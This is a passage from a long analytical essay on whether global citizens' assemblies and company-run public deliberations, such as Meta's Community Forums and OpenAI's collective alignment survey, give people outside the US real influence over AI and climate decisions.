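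The evaluators also had ties to the project that might concern outsiders. Global Assembly calls the evaluation external, and none of the researchers helped design the assembly. But Nicole Curato, the lead author, chaired one of its advisory committees, her research centre was a founding partner, and another evaluator had been a notetaker. Someone filed a complaint about a conflict of interest, and an independent assessment found no case to pursue. The ties don't seem to have softened the evaluation, which is frank about failures.

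It found that people with very different lives said fairly similar things. Most speakers wanted faster and fairer action on climate change within today's economic and political systems. Few discussed how to adapt to a hotter climate, although adaptation matters enormously in poor countries, and nobody argued that economies should stop growing. The Knowledge and Wisdom Committee may have influenced these views, since its members held similar ones and had decided to concentrate on what the world could do in the next five years.

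The evaluators also heard no climate denial, even though 32 per cent of the members had said at the start that climate change was not a global crisis. Some members felt they had known too little to answer the question when they joined, and a person can worry about climate change without calling it a crisis. Others may have changed their minds as they learned more. But some may have kept their doubts to themselves, in which case their views were missing from the discussion even though the draw had put them in the assembly.

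There is some evidence of this kind of silence on another subject. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on the island where they lived, but held back for fear of offending a Chinese member in their group. Such courtesy probably helped keep 98 people in the assembly, but it also hid the sort of conflict of interests that a global assembly could bring into the open. A representative from the island's government might have been more willing to raise the complaint.

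The sessions often felt like school. Members wanted to learn about climate change, and they did, but many treated the facilitators as teachers and the experts as infallible. Most experts appeared in recorded videos, so members couldn't ask them questions. Facilitators asked each person in turn for an answer, and one facilitator said that people often reworded the text in front of them. Facilitators also worked from a detailed script that others had written, though the organisers changed parts of it when the facilitators complained. Curato and colleagues saw a few real exchanges, including one about how fast countries should give up coal, but concluded that the assembly had been much better at collective learning than at collective deliberation.

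That conclusion weakens the case for trusting the votes. Members' recommendations may be better than their initial opinions if they weigh the arguments. But if they mostly absorb a booklet, the recommendations may reflect little more than its contents, and a developer could get the same result by writing a good booklet of its own.

The Global Assembly also had problems with payments and governance. Some hosts received funds late, a few members were never paid in full, and people with a grievance didn't know whom to approach because the assembly had no independent board. The local organisations that kept it going had little say in major decisions. "We made the Global Assembly happen," one of their coordinators told the evaluators. The assembly aims to give poorer countries more power, but its own management reproduced some of the usual hierarchy.

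Even so, 97 per cent of the members who answered a survey found the experience very or quite valuable. Some became activists at home, and one changed careers to work for an environmental charity. One member, Mulki Devi, a farmer from the Indian state of Bihar, argued that "we who suffer the most from climate change should be given a place", a quote that Global Assembly (2022) printed at the front of its summary.

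### What happened in Glasgow

According to *Global Assembly demands climate action*, the organisers initially thought the results could bring a breakthrough in the climate negotiations, and one of the hosts spoke of a permanent institution with more than 10 million participants a year. Closer to the conference, and especially after it, the organisers described the assembly as a prototype.

The organisers did get the declaration in front of important people. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, spoke at the launch, as did Laurence Tubiana, one of the architects of the 2015 Paris Agreement. The launch was in the public part of the conference. The organisers also secured five slots at events for accredited participants, but these too were outside the negotiating rooms. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Alok Sharma, the president of the conference, both praised the assembly.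 Sharma said he was "committed to bringing the voice of global citizens into the heart of COP26".

Conway-Lamb and colleagues found that no institution had formally endorsed the assembly's agenda or committed to act on its results. Afterwards, neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the recommendations, and participating countries rarely mentioned them. The researchers struggled to identify any significant change, or even any learning, within powerful institutions. Their peer-reviewed study isn't an independent check on the evaluation, because all six researchers also worked on the evaluation and drew on much of the same evidence.

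By the counterfactual test, the assembly had almost no influence on the Glasgow negotiations. One organiser told the researchers that it was hard to claim any substantive effect on policy, because the members announced their declaration on the first day of the conference, well after most of the negotiating had happened. Several delegates may have left thinking differently about climate change, but nobody has identified a decision that would have been different without the assembly.

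Sharma's remark is an example of consultative cover, because he took credit for including the world's citizens in a process that had no obligation to respond to them. The assembly probably gave the conference little cover, though, since the evaluators found only 56 English-language articles about it online and its Twitter account had 2,225 followers. The coverage was almost entirely favourable, so a better-known assembly with equally little influence would have given the conference more cover.

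The organisers had partly chosen this position. They feared that governments would co-opt the assembly, so they didn't actively seek a formal endorsement from the UN's climate body. They also debated whether to steer members towards fossil fuels and coal, which they expected to be a major topic in Glasgow, but decided to let members set their own agenda. The conference ended with a dispute over whether countries should agree to "phase out" coal power or only to "phase down" its use, with India and China pressing for the weaker phrase. An assembly with 18 Indian and 18 Chinese members could have given negotiators an interesting recommendation on that wording, though it might have changed nothing.

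The broad question had a similar effect. Members of the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee thought ordinary people could offer moral guidance but not detailed policy recommendations. Citizens in France's climate assembly drafted legislation, which is evidence against that view. The organisers, one of whom said "We are governance people, not climate people," also lacked contacts and experience in climate diplomacy.

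Conway-Lamb and colleagues describe the problem as one of coupling, the links between a mini-public and the institutions around it. An institution can take over an assembly if the links are too tight, or ignore it if there are hardly any. The Global Assembly had few links, and they ran in one direction. Its members sent a declaration and got nothing back. It also gained little from its independence, because its members' proposals mostly stayed within conventional climate policy and so did little to challenge the negotiators. The researchers recommend that a future assembly take up particular items on an institution's agenda, meet in time for the decision and stay independent enough to reject the usual options.

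This advice is sensible, but following it requires an institution that is willing to take part. The French president had promised in advance to act on his assembly's results, and French voters could punish him if he didn't, whereas nobody in Glasgow answered to a worldwide electorate.

At the outset, about 70 per cent of members expected the assembly to make a lot of difference or a considerable one, but after the conference little more than half did. The organisers later admitted that they had conveyed overly optimistic expectations. This loss of confidence is itself a problem for outsiders, because people who give up 68 hours and see nothing change may be harder to recruit next time.

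Defenders of the assembly can reply that it shouldn't be judged by its effect on one conference. Its organisers showed that people from 49 countries and territories, many of them poor, could work together for weeks across at least 13 languages, which nobody had done before. Institutions rarely change because of a single document, and others have since built on the idea, including those behind the 2026 Global Citizens' Assembly. The political theorist John Dryzek, in his foreword to the evaluation, adds that the alternatives are poor, because earlier UN consultations were haphazard and had little effect, and campaign groups don't resemble the world's population. These arguments support trying again, but they don't show that the first assembly influenced climate policy. No evidence available in Glasgow could have refuted the claim that the effects would come later.

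### Lafont's objection

An assembly that gained real power would face a different problem. The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving mini-publics the power to decide would require everyone else to defer to them blindly. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Members of a mini-public resemble the population when they arrive.
2. Learning and discussion change their opinions, which is the reason for bringing them together.
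3. So their final opinions may differ from those of most people outside.
4. The people outside did not choose the members and cannot correct or remove them.
5. So if the mini-public's decision is binding, people outside have to obey conclusions they may reject, from a group they do not control.

The views of assembly members can differ widely from the public's. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia voted by 146 to 7, or 95 per cent, for a new electoral system. In a referendum the next year, about 58 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 per cent the government required. That difference is too large to be sampling error. Unlike most voters, the members had spent most of a year studying electoral systems.

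Lafont argues that being right isn't enough in a democracy, because people should be able to see the laws they live under as their own. She thinks that even if a mini-public such as the assembly reaches a better view, its members and supporters should persuade everyone else. She would keep mini-publics and let citizens use them to start a debate, challenge a majority or draw attention to something the public has overlooked.

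One reply is that people already defer to judges, experts and members of parliament. Lafont can accept this and point out that voters can remove members of parliament, who can change the laws that judges apply. Nobody can vote out a mini-public, which usually dissolves as soon as it has finished its work.

A better reply is that deference needn't be blind. Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren suggest that people can treat a mini-public as a trusted source of information, much as they might treat a well-informed friend with nothing to gain. In Oregon, a panel of about two dozen voters studies a ballot proposal and writes a short statement of its findings and the arguments on each side. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it sends to voters. Voters can follow it, ignore it or check its reasons before deciding the question themselves. This answers Lafont's objection, but only because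 a vote follows the panel's work.

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that lotteries are democratic in their own right because they give everyone an equal chance to take part in governing, while elections favour people who are rich, confident or well known. This is persuasive in a town that holds assemblies regularly, where a resident may well serve one day. But a person who lived through 60 yearly global assemblies of 100 members would have about one chance in 1.3 million of ever serving. An equal chance that small gives people very little power, though most of them have no realistic chance of winning an election either.

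The objection doesn't apply to an assembly that only gives advice, since nobody has to defer to advice. The 2021 assembly did not ask anyone to obey it, and no one did. But non-Americans want influence over US decisions on AI, and the more influence an assembly has, the more the objection applies to it.

### When the others live in 190 countries

Lafont's objection is stronger when applied to a global assembly. If Irish voters dislike what their government does with an assembly's recommendations, they can elect another government. There is no world parliament where a majority could reverse a global assembly's decision, and no worldwide referendum like British Columbia's. People would also have trouble scrutinising the recommendations, because they don't share a language or a press, and most would never hear that the assembly had met.

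People are also less likely to find a member they can trust for being like them in a global assembly. Among 99 Irish members, an Irish farmer will probably find someone from the countryside who knows what he worries about. A Kenyan would have found no other Kenyan in the 2021 assembly, and would have had to trust an Ethiopian or a Zambian to raise the concerns she would have raised. They probably would if the question were about an engineered epidemic, but she would be right to worry if it were about which country's workers should get help after losing their jobs to an AI agent.

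Yet Lafont compares rule by a mini-public with a democracy in which people could have decided for themselves. The woman in Nairobi has no such option when a San Francisco developer releases an agent. She already has to accept the decision of a board of directors she can't remove. Moving some of the board's power to 100 people chosen by lottery from around the world wouldn't take away any control she has. She would still be deferring to strangers, but they would be more likely than the directors to have incomes and fears like hers.

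This reply works only where the assembly would replace a decision-maker that outsiders don't control. Suppose instead that Kenya's parliament is considering a law against such agents, and the developer tells it that a global assembly has approved them. Kenyans elected their parliament, perhaps imperfectly, so they would lose control if it deferred to an assembly they didn't choose. Lafont's objection applies in full in this case.

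Americans also have a complaint. They elect Congress, which can regulate US developers. If Congress agreed to follow a global assembly, American voters would exchange all of that power for about four seats in 100. Cosmopolitans might answer that Americans were never entitled to decide alone on something that affects everyone. But an American who lost her job because of the assembly's decision would be in much the same position as the woman in Nairobi is now.

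How much other people must defer to an assembly depends on its powers. If it could only require a developer to publish a reasoned reply, people who disagreed with the members could keep arguing with them and with the developer. If it could delay a release by three months, those people would have to accept the delay, which might matter a great deal to someone waiting for a medical use of the system. They would have to defer most if the assembly's approval let the developer go ahead over the objections of elected governments.

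## Global assemblies after 2021 and the proposals for one on AI

Nobody in power had to respond to the 2021 assembly, so the organisers of its successors looked for institutions that would. They call this "docking", which means getting an institution to agree in advance to receive citizens' recommendations. Docking can help non-Americans with AI only if the recommendations reach someone who controls a US project or has leverage over those who do.

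### The 2026 assembly on food and climate

In September 2024, campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in New York, alongside a UN summit. Its backers included Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, according to *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025). Reema Patel directs the assembly and Rich Wilson runs the Iswe Foundation, which is helping to set it up, so they were describing their own project. They expected the assembly to begin with climate and turn to AI in early 2026.

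The assembly that opened on January 17, 2026 discussed food and climate change instead. Its 105 members came from 60 countries and territories and met online for 14 three-hour sessions, a total of 42 hours compared with 68 in 2021. Recruitment worked much as before, but the organisers gave slightly more places to regions that climate change threatens, according to Bürgerrat's *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026). Curato and colleagues had suggested this change after the first assembly. Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* features Ahmad Marzuki, who fishes off Semarang in Indonesia. A few years ago he could catch 20 kilos or more in a day, and now he may catch four or five.

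The members had to say what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food. The organisers published the members' answers as Global Assemblies' *22 Calls to Action*. On farming, the organisers drew out three priorities: fairer conditions, stronger local economies and long-term investment in resilience (Global Assemblies' *Food + Climate + Farming*). The Orbital's *Rethinking How We Feed the World*, a sympathetic secondary account, reports over 70 per cent agreement that the food system, rather than individual eating habits, has to change. Few agriculture ministers would say they opposed fairer conditions for farmers, so with priorities this broad it would be hard to tell later whether the assembly had changed a minister's mind.

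The biggest difference from 2021 is that the coalition behind the second assembly includes some governments, while the first organisers kept their distance from them. In *The Case for a Global Climate Assembly*, Tubiana and Ana Toni, then Brazil's national secretary for climate change, pointed to Ireland and France, where assemblies had led to referendums and helped shape a climate law. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, says that the organisers developed the food assembly with the Brazilian government, which hosted the COP30 climate conference. Davies offers this as proof that such assemblies can be connected to global decision-making.

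That is hard to accept, because the members could not have influenced COP30, which ended in November 2025, eight weeks before they first met. Brazil still held the conference presidency for most of 2026 and could have carried the 22 calls into later talks. But by December 2026 an official reply to the calls from Brazil or any other backer was hard to find, and the governments involved had not promised one.

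The calls concern food, and none of the three named backers runs a frontier AI project. If the same coalition held an assembly on AI, Ireland would be its most useful member, because several US developers have their European headquarters there. Irish officials can question those companies about European rules but can't tell the companies when to start a training run.

### Five options for AI

In the same month as the New York launch, Connected by Data published an options paper on global citizen deliberation about AI, developed with Iswe and another organisation, Kiito. Connected by Data is a British non-profit that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. *OpenGovHub discussion* (Davies, 2024) advertised a meeting in Washington for civil society groups on the paper's five proposals.

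The options are templates, so the convenor and the recipient depend partly on who picks one up. The most likely arrangements are these:

| Option | Likely convenor | Who receives the result | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens review an AI summit or an international scientific report | A charity or university working beside the summit | The summit's hosts and guests, or the scientists | Nothing |
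| An independent global assembly on AI | A coalition of civil society groups, perhaps with friendly governments | Governments, international bodies and companies in general | Nothing |
| Local dialogues around the world on shared questions | A small central team with many local hosts | The central team, which sends a summary to an international body | Nothing |
| A "collective intelligence" process, in which software gathers and sorts the views of very many people | Whoever pays for it, possibly an AI developer | Usually the same body | Whatever it has promised |
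| AI as an added topic in other deliberations | The government, city or organisation that already runs them | Usually the same body | Whatever its existing rules require |

A small trial of the first option took place in 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI summit. Members of a People's Panel spent four days following the summit's webcasts and fringe events and questioned experts who had taken part. Davies thinks this helped the panel fit its recommendations to what the summit was discussing. Heads of US developers attended the summit, so a panel like this can raise questions where people who control US projects may hear them, but its influence on those projects depends on whether they listen.

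An independent global assembly would have less access than that unless it first found a recipient for its recommendations. It could send them to OpenAI, but so could any member of the public.

The best evidence for local dialogues comes from a single country. In 2025 Britain's Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions about generative AI. Teachers ran them from a shared toolkit, and more than 1,000 students took part over six weeks. Many stressed how much their relationships with teachers mattered. According to Davies, whose organisation worked on the project, the department then changed its standards for AI in schools. If he is right, the students had real influence, because the department that consulted them also wrote the standards. A summary of dialogues in 50 countries, sent to the UN, would reach nobody with that power over a US developer.

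The fourth option has the shortest route when a developer pays for it, because the results go straight to the company. It also carries the greatest risk that the consultation will serve only as cover. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, a foundation that promotes citizens' assemblies, asks whether an organisation can commission its own democratic oversight or is only seeking legitimacy (DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*).

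The fifth option can impose the firmest duties. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council sets topics for assemblies, and the regional parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. An assembly there on AI would therefore get an answer, but from a parliament that serves about 80,000 people and has no authority over a company in California.

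Connected by Data and its partners knew that a global assembly on AI lacked an institution to receive its results. Patel and Wilson list four next steps from the options paper, the first of which is to develop "institutional docking". The others are investment in large-scale deliberation, infrastructure for learning, and ties with social movements.

### A Citizens' Track

The Citizens' Track is an attempt to build this link, and it borrows from a similar track that campaigners launched at COP30. It began with an online workshop in early 2026 that Connected by Data and Iswe ran with the Swiss foreign ministry. More than 50 people joined. Connected by Data recorded that some of them distrusted the UN because they had heard that organisers of its AI for Good summit had censored critical speeches.

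On July 6, 2026, four researchers from Connected by Data, Iswe, the University of Sheffield and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a white paper setting out the plan. Communities would hold their own assemblies on AI, international bodies would agree to take notice of them, and "docking points" would connect the two. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies describes a docking point as a space where leaders hear, consider and engage with evidence from public deliberations. His earlier submission to the UN gave examples, including a chance to influence a meeting's agenda beforehand and a slot on the programme. It also proposed that a standing track should record how public input had changed the discussion and report back to the people who gave it.

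That last idea is probably the most valuable, because it would produce the evidence of influence that assemblies have lacked, as long as the record also covered officials' earlier plans.

The white paper relies on a collection of over 80 consultations about AI from the past five years as evidence that the public can handle the subject. They involved more than 200,000 people in over 95 countries, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). These totals measure participation, but not how many of the consultations changed a decision or how many of those decisions belonged to a US company.

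A docking point is L1 at most on the Democracy Levels scale. What a woman in Nairobi said at a community assembly could reach a UN meeting two months later. That is more than she has now, but someone at the meeting would still have to take it to the AI companies in San Francisco.

### What the UN Dialogue did with it

The track's first target was the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in 2025. Its mandate is to "discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons learned" and hold open discussions (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*). It can't make rules. The first meeting, in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, drew more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*).

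The campaigners had tried to influence the Dialogue early. In March one of them spoke at an official consultation, in a slot that a Sheffield colleague shared with him (Connected by Data's *Informal Stakeholder Consultation on the Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)). But the draft agenda was already out when they finished their written submission, so for 2026 they asked mostly for additions that would fit around it, such as exhibition space and video links with citizens' panels elsewhere. The white paper appeared on the day the Dialogue opened, much as the 2021 declaration had reached Glasgow on the first day of the conference.

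They got an official side event, a breakfast roundtable at the Geneva Graduate Institute. A workshop on next steps followed in the UN's building on July 8, the day after the Dialogue closed (Davies (2026), in *Citizens’ Track on AI Governance*). The Dialogue's co-chairs also spoke at a civil society gathering the track had helped coordinate, according to the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on human rights and technology. So the people in charge had opportunities to learn about the proposal.

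Their summary of the two days, as reported in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas where views were converging: the promise and risks of AI for development, the gaps between countries in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four mentions a citizens' track or people chosen by lot. The closest is a call for "multistakeholder engagement", which in UN practice mostly means companies, charities, universities and technical bodies. People on the track's first call had complained that this arrangement favours those with money and specialised knowledge.

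The proposal may do better at the second meeting, in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, because a first meeting rarely adopts a new institution. The General Assembly's president appointed new co-chairs for it in October 2026, so the campaigners will have to introduce themselves again (United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Because the meeting is moving to New York, most foreign participants will also need the US government's permission to enter the country. Davies's submission had already named visas as an obstacle for groups from poorer countries. The track's other target is Switzerland's AI summit in Geneva, also in 2027.

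Suppose the second Dialogue grants everything the campaigners want, and an assembly in Nairobi asks developers to give six months' warning before they release AI agents that do customer-service work. This would change a US release only if a docking point accepted the request, the co-chairs included it in their summary, a government took it up, and a US developer or official agreed. If each step had a 50 per cent chance, the request would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. Fifty per cent is generous for the last step, because in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Unless a government with some bargaining power takes up the request, it will go no further than the co-chairs' summary.

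Davies and his co-authors expect accountability to come partly from "hard civic power" and from communities that audit AI systems or withdraw their consent to them, which is a better answer than persuasion alone. If assemblies in 50 countries asked for the same six months, politicians there might make it a condition of public contracts, and developers would notice. The politicians would then hold the leverage, and the assemblies would push them to use it. This could work even without the UN meeting, but it needs many well-known assemblies that agree with each other.

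### The case for staying local

Stefaan Verhulst, who co-founded the research centre GovLab, and Claudia Chwalisz think campaigners should put less money into a single global assembly. In Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, they call their alternative "AI localism". Roughly, they argue:

1. Public deliberation is useful when it leads to decisions that somebody carries out.
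2. At the global level, no public authority has the teeth to carry them out.
3. Global assemblies also tend to produce recommendations too broad to act on.
4. Local and regional governments can act, and know the places where people use AI.
5. So money for deliberation will usually do more good there.

Their evidence for the third step is the 2021 declaration, which they describe as seven high-level, one-sentence statements. One is that governments and people must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. It is fair to criticise the statements as too general, but this was partly because the organisers had set a broad question. A global assembly could vote on a question that is specific enough, such as whether developers should give six months' warning.

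Verhulst and Chwalisz claim four advantages for local bodies. Residents know how an AI system will work in their own hospitals and schools. They trust a process they can see. Continuing contact can earn a system a "social license", meaning informal consent from the community. A citizens' assembly with enough time can weigh trade-offs and agree on proposals. GovLab's database lists 153 examples of AI localism, but the list doesn't show how well they worked. Verhulst and Chwalisz propose local and regional assemblies, assemblies on EU policy, training for local people, and local rules for data. They present all this as a base for global governance and say they do not reject the global level.

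Local assemblies are better than a global one for decisions about how AI is used. If Nairobi's county government wants to buy software that sorts hospital patients, for example, an assembly of residents can say which mistakes they would find unforgivable, and the county can refuse to buy it.

It does much less for the woman who lost her customer-service job, because her county did not decide whether the agent was released or whether the retailer used it. Replying more generally to those who look to lower levels of government, Patel and Wilson argue that power over AI "currently lies at the global level", in a handful of companies and state-backed laboratories, while national regulation mostly responds to harm after it happens.

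Their reply is right about Nairobi, but it doesn't fully support their case. The companies they name have worldwide effects, but each is based in a country whose government can regulate it. OpenAI's decisions are made in San Francisco, and in Washington if the US government chooses to use its power. A global assembly has no more authority in either city than a Kenyan one does. It can claim to speak for more people, which may make its recommendations harder to dismiss, and it can deal with questions on which Kenya and India would want different things. Neither advantage gets the recommendations to anyone who controls a release.

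Among the localists' own proposals, the EU assemblies would have the widest effect. EU law applies to US developers that sell in Europe, so an assembly that changed the law could change a product. It might also have affected the retailer. But its members would be Europeans, who might welcome cheaper customer service.

Some local bodies are close to US projects. Tech Policy Press lists a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, panels in Utah and a state programme called Engaged California. California's legislature can pass laws that bind the developers based there, and its members have a reason to listen to residents, who vote. A Californian panel therefore has a better way to influence a US project than anything the UN has been offered, but people abroad have no place on it. Its organisers could take written or video evidence from workers in Nairobi before residents deliberate. This would cost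 little and make the workers witnesses, though Californians would still decide what to recommend.

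## Public deliberations run by AI developers

An AI developer can ask people abroad for their views without waiting for a parliament or the UN. It can choose whom to invite and act on their answers immediately. In 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta began asking members of the public how their models should behave. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine, wrote that the companies were "getting ahead of the curve" as public anxiety about AI rose. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) compares projects at four companies, including Google.

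An AI developer that runs its own public deliberation can easily use it to make its decisions look as if the public shaped them, because the same company picks the subject, pays for the event and chooses which answers to act on.

### Deliberative polls, preference surveys and collective drafting

People often call all of these exercises "deliberation", but the companies used three different methods.

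In a deliberative poll, people answer a survey, read a briefing, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, devised the method in the late 1980s. A control group answers only the two surveys. If support for a rule rises by 10 points among participants and by 3 points in the control group, the researchers can attribute about 7 points to the event. The final survey shows what participants think once they know more, but not what they would have proposed themselves, because they rate proposals that someone else wrote.

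In a preference survey, each person compares or rates answers alone. These surveys are cheap enough to cover hundreds of cases, and a developer can learn from them which answer people like in each case, but not whether they would still like it after talking to somebody it harms.

In collective drafting, participants write rules and vote on each other's. They can raise subjects the organiser never thought of, which is harder with the other two methods. The votes show which rules are popular, but not what a model should do when two popular rules conflict.

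### Meta's forums

Meta has used deliberative polls more than any other developer. It calls them Community Forums and runs them with Fishkin's lab. Meta listed six on its website in June 2026:

| Date | Subject | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Climate misinformation (a pilot) | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, United States | 257 |
| December 2022 | Bullying in the metaverse, Meta's virtual worlds | 32 countries | 6,488 |
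| October 2023 | Chatbots | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| October 2024 | AI agents | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| November 2025 | AI agents, with five other companies | India, United States | 503 |
| November 2025 | Wearables, such as AI glasses | India, United States | 550 |

Most participants in Meta's 2023 forum, 1,152 of the 1,545, lived outside the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how participants were recruited. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and 5,476 of them said they were interested. Stanford invited 3,974 of those and kept the rest as a control group. About 39 per cent of those invited took part over a weekend in late October.

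Chang and colleagues weighted their findings by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and concluded too confidently that the results hold for the whole population of each country. Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov interviewed took part, and weighting by age can't correct for an unusual interest in chatbots. About 60 per cent of the American participants had used ChatGPT or something similar, whereas only 23 per cent of US adults surveyed by the Pew Research Center in February 2024 had ever used ChatGPT.

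Participants in Meta's forum also met separately by country, in their own language, so a German who disliked a proposal never had to explain why to a Brazilian who liked it. Meta received four national results and could decide for itself what to do when they differed. In the Global Assembly, people from different countries shared discussion groups, though politeness sometimes kept them quiet.

### Before and after the 2023 forum

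Meta organised the forum around the principles that should guide chatbots, and chose the four countries, all of which had many Meta users. Stanford directed the design with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy. An advisory committee vetted the briefing. Participants rated 38 proposals. The table gives the percentage who favoured each of three proposals before and after the discussions.

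| A chatbot should use | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past conversations, even if the user doesn't know | 42 → 30 | 34 → 25 | 45 → 38 | 44 → 34 |
| Past conversations, if the user knows and can delete them | 77 → 83 | 78 → 81 | 75 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| The user's online activity, to personalise answers | 70 → 65 | 33 → 32 | 57 → 59 | 47 → 43 |

Participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States wanted to know what a chatbot remembered about them, and more so after discussing it. But the law may already have required Meta to do most of this outside the United States. European data protection law requires companies to tell people in Germany and Spain how they use personal data, and gives people a right to have it deleted in many cases. Brazil has a similar law, but the United States has no national law that broadly guarantees these rights.

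The proposal on online activity divided the countries much more. Twice as many Brazilians as Germans favoured it, so a single default would disappoint one group or the other. Majorities in all four countries accepted the idea if the chatbot asked for permission first, which suggests a possible compromise.

In Brazil, 77 per cent of participants said chatbots should draw perspectives from the country where the company created them, which for Meta's chatbot means the United States. Support in the other three countries was between 48 and 58 per cent. Yet majorities in all four countries also wanted chatbots to cite the user's local media and national organisations, even when these contradicted the maker's values. Participants could approve of both proposals because they rated each one separately. The forum's results therefore don't establish which sources Meta's chatbot should follow when American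 and Brazilian ones disagree.

### The 2024 forum

A year later Meta held a second forum, this time on AI agents and in countries outside the West. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants preferred agents suited to their culture or region over standardised ones, and favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotional cues. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, adds that participants wanted agents to tell users when they were responding to such cues. People were less comfortable with agents that completed tasks without their knowledge.

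Afterwards Meta promised to publish more about what it does with the results, and the lab promised to call participants from every forum since 2022 to tell them how Meta had responded. These promises are useful, and more than the Global Assembly's members got from the Glasgow climate summit. But the calls would only tell participants about choices Meta had already made, which they can't change.

### Did a forum produce mute assist?

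Meta gives one example of a forum changing a product. It says the December 2022 metaverse forum "played a direct role" in adding mute assist to Horizon, its virtual-reality platform.

Meta announced in its release notes for version 131 of Horizon Worlds that it was testing a feature called mute assist in certain virtual worlds. Users choose a comfort level, and the software then either mutes other people's swearing automatically or offers a quick way to mute the speaker.

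Meta is the only source for the claim that the forum, with its 6,488 participants, helped bring about the feature that mutes swearing. Meta says the guiding question was how far platform owners are responsible for protecting people from bullying, so a tool against verbal abuse would be a natural response. But Meta was already building such tools. Earlier in 2022 it had added a "personal boundary" that keeps other people's avatars at a distance, and a setting that garbles strangers' voices. A feature that mutes swearing therefore looks like a likely next step even without the forum.

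The forum might have led Meta to give mute assist, its swearing filter, a higher priority among planned features, or to keep it when it would otherwise have been cut from the budget. Meta could settle whether it did by publishing its list of planned features from before December 2022. Until then, the best evidence that any of Meta's forums changed a product is one sentence about mute assist on the company's own website.

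### Six companies ask about agents

In November 2025 Cohere, DoorDash, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal joined Meta for what Stanford called the first industry-wide forum. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI did not join. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes the forum as "putting everyday people at the center of decisions about AI agents". Academics and non-profits, including the US-based Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance.

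The 503 participants were happy to let agents do repetitive, low-risk tasks and wary of letting them handle medical or financial ones. They became more open to the riskier tasks if the agent had to get a person's approval before the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about their culture and adapt to it, instead of guessing from their location or language.

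Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said that the findings "underscore the importance of our key focus areas". That may well be true, but it also suggests that the findings matched priorities Cohere already had. If Cohere was already working on privacy and safeguards, then by the counterfactual test the public's requests for them changed little.

Meta held its forum on wearables in the same month. The results for the 319 American participants, published by Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, are more awkward for the company. Opposition to glasses that decide for themselves what to record rose from 55 to 73 per cent. Support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36 to 24 per cent. Only 24 per cent wanted companies to make the rules for public places, while 39 per cent wanted governments to and 68 per cent would leave it to users. (People could support more than one.)

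One of Meta's questions was about work similar to the Nairobi woman's old job. Meta asked whether AI glasses would help people in "office-based roles like customer service" to develop their skills, which assumes that those people still have jobs. After the discussions, 55 per cent of the Americans thought the glasses would help.

Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said that more companies would join a second industry-wide forum in 2026. The forum's results were hard to find late in the year, though the lab held an invitation-only symposium for industry leaders and experts in July. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* lists its subjects as trust in AI, public knowledge of it, and the "obstacles people face in adopting AI". A company that sells AI agents has good reason to study those obstacles, but doing so treats people's reluctance as something to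 overcome, while a deliberation should leave open whether the reluctance is justified.

### OpenAI's collective alignment study

OpenAI started in 2023 by giving grants to ten teams to develop ways of collecting public input. Two years later it ran a preference survey of its own. The survey concerned the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the procedure, which went roughly like this:

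1. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including Kenya. About a third lived in the United States, and all of them could read English.
2. It chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer, and generated four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices, for between 5 and 20 prompts each.
3. A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.
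4. OpenAI looked for patterns in the disagreements and turned them into proposed changes. A researcher did this by reading the responses, and an automated system did it separately.
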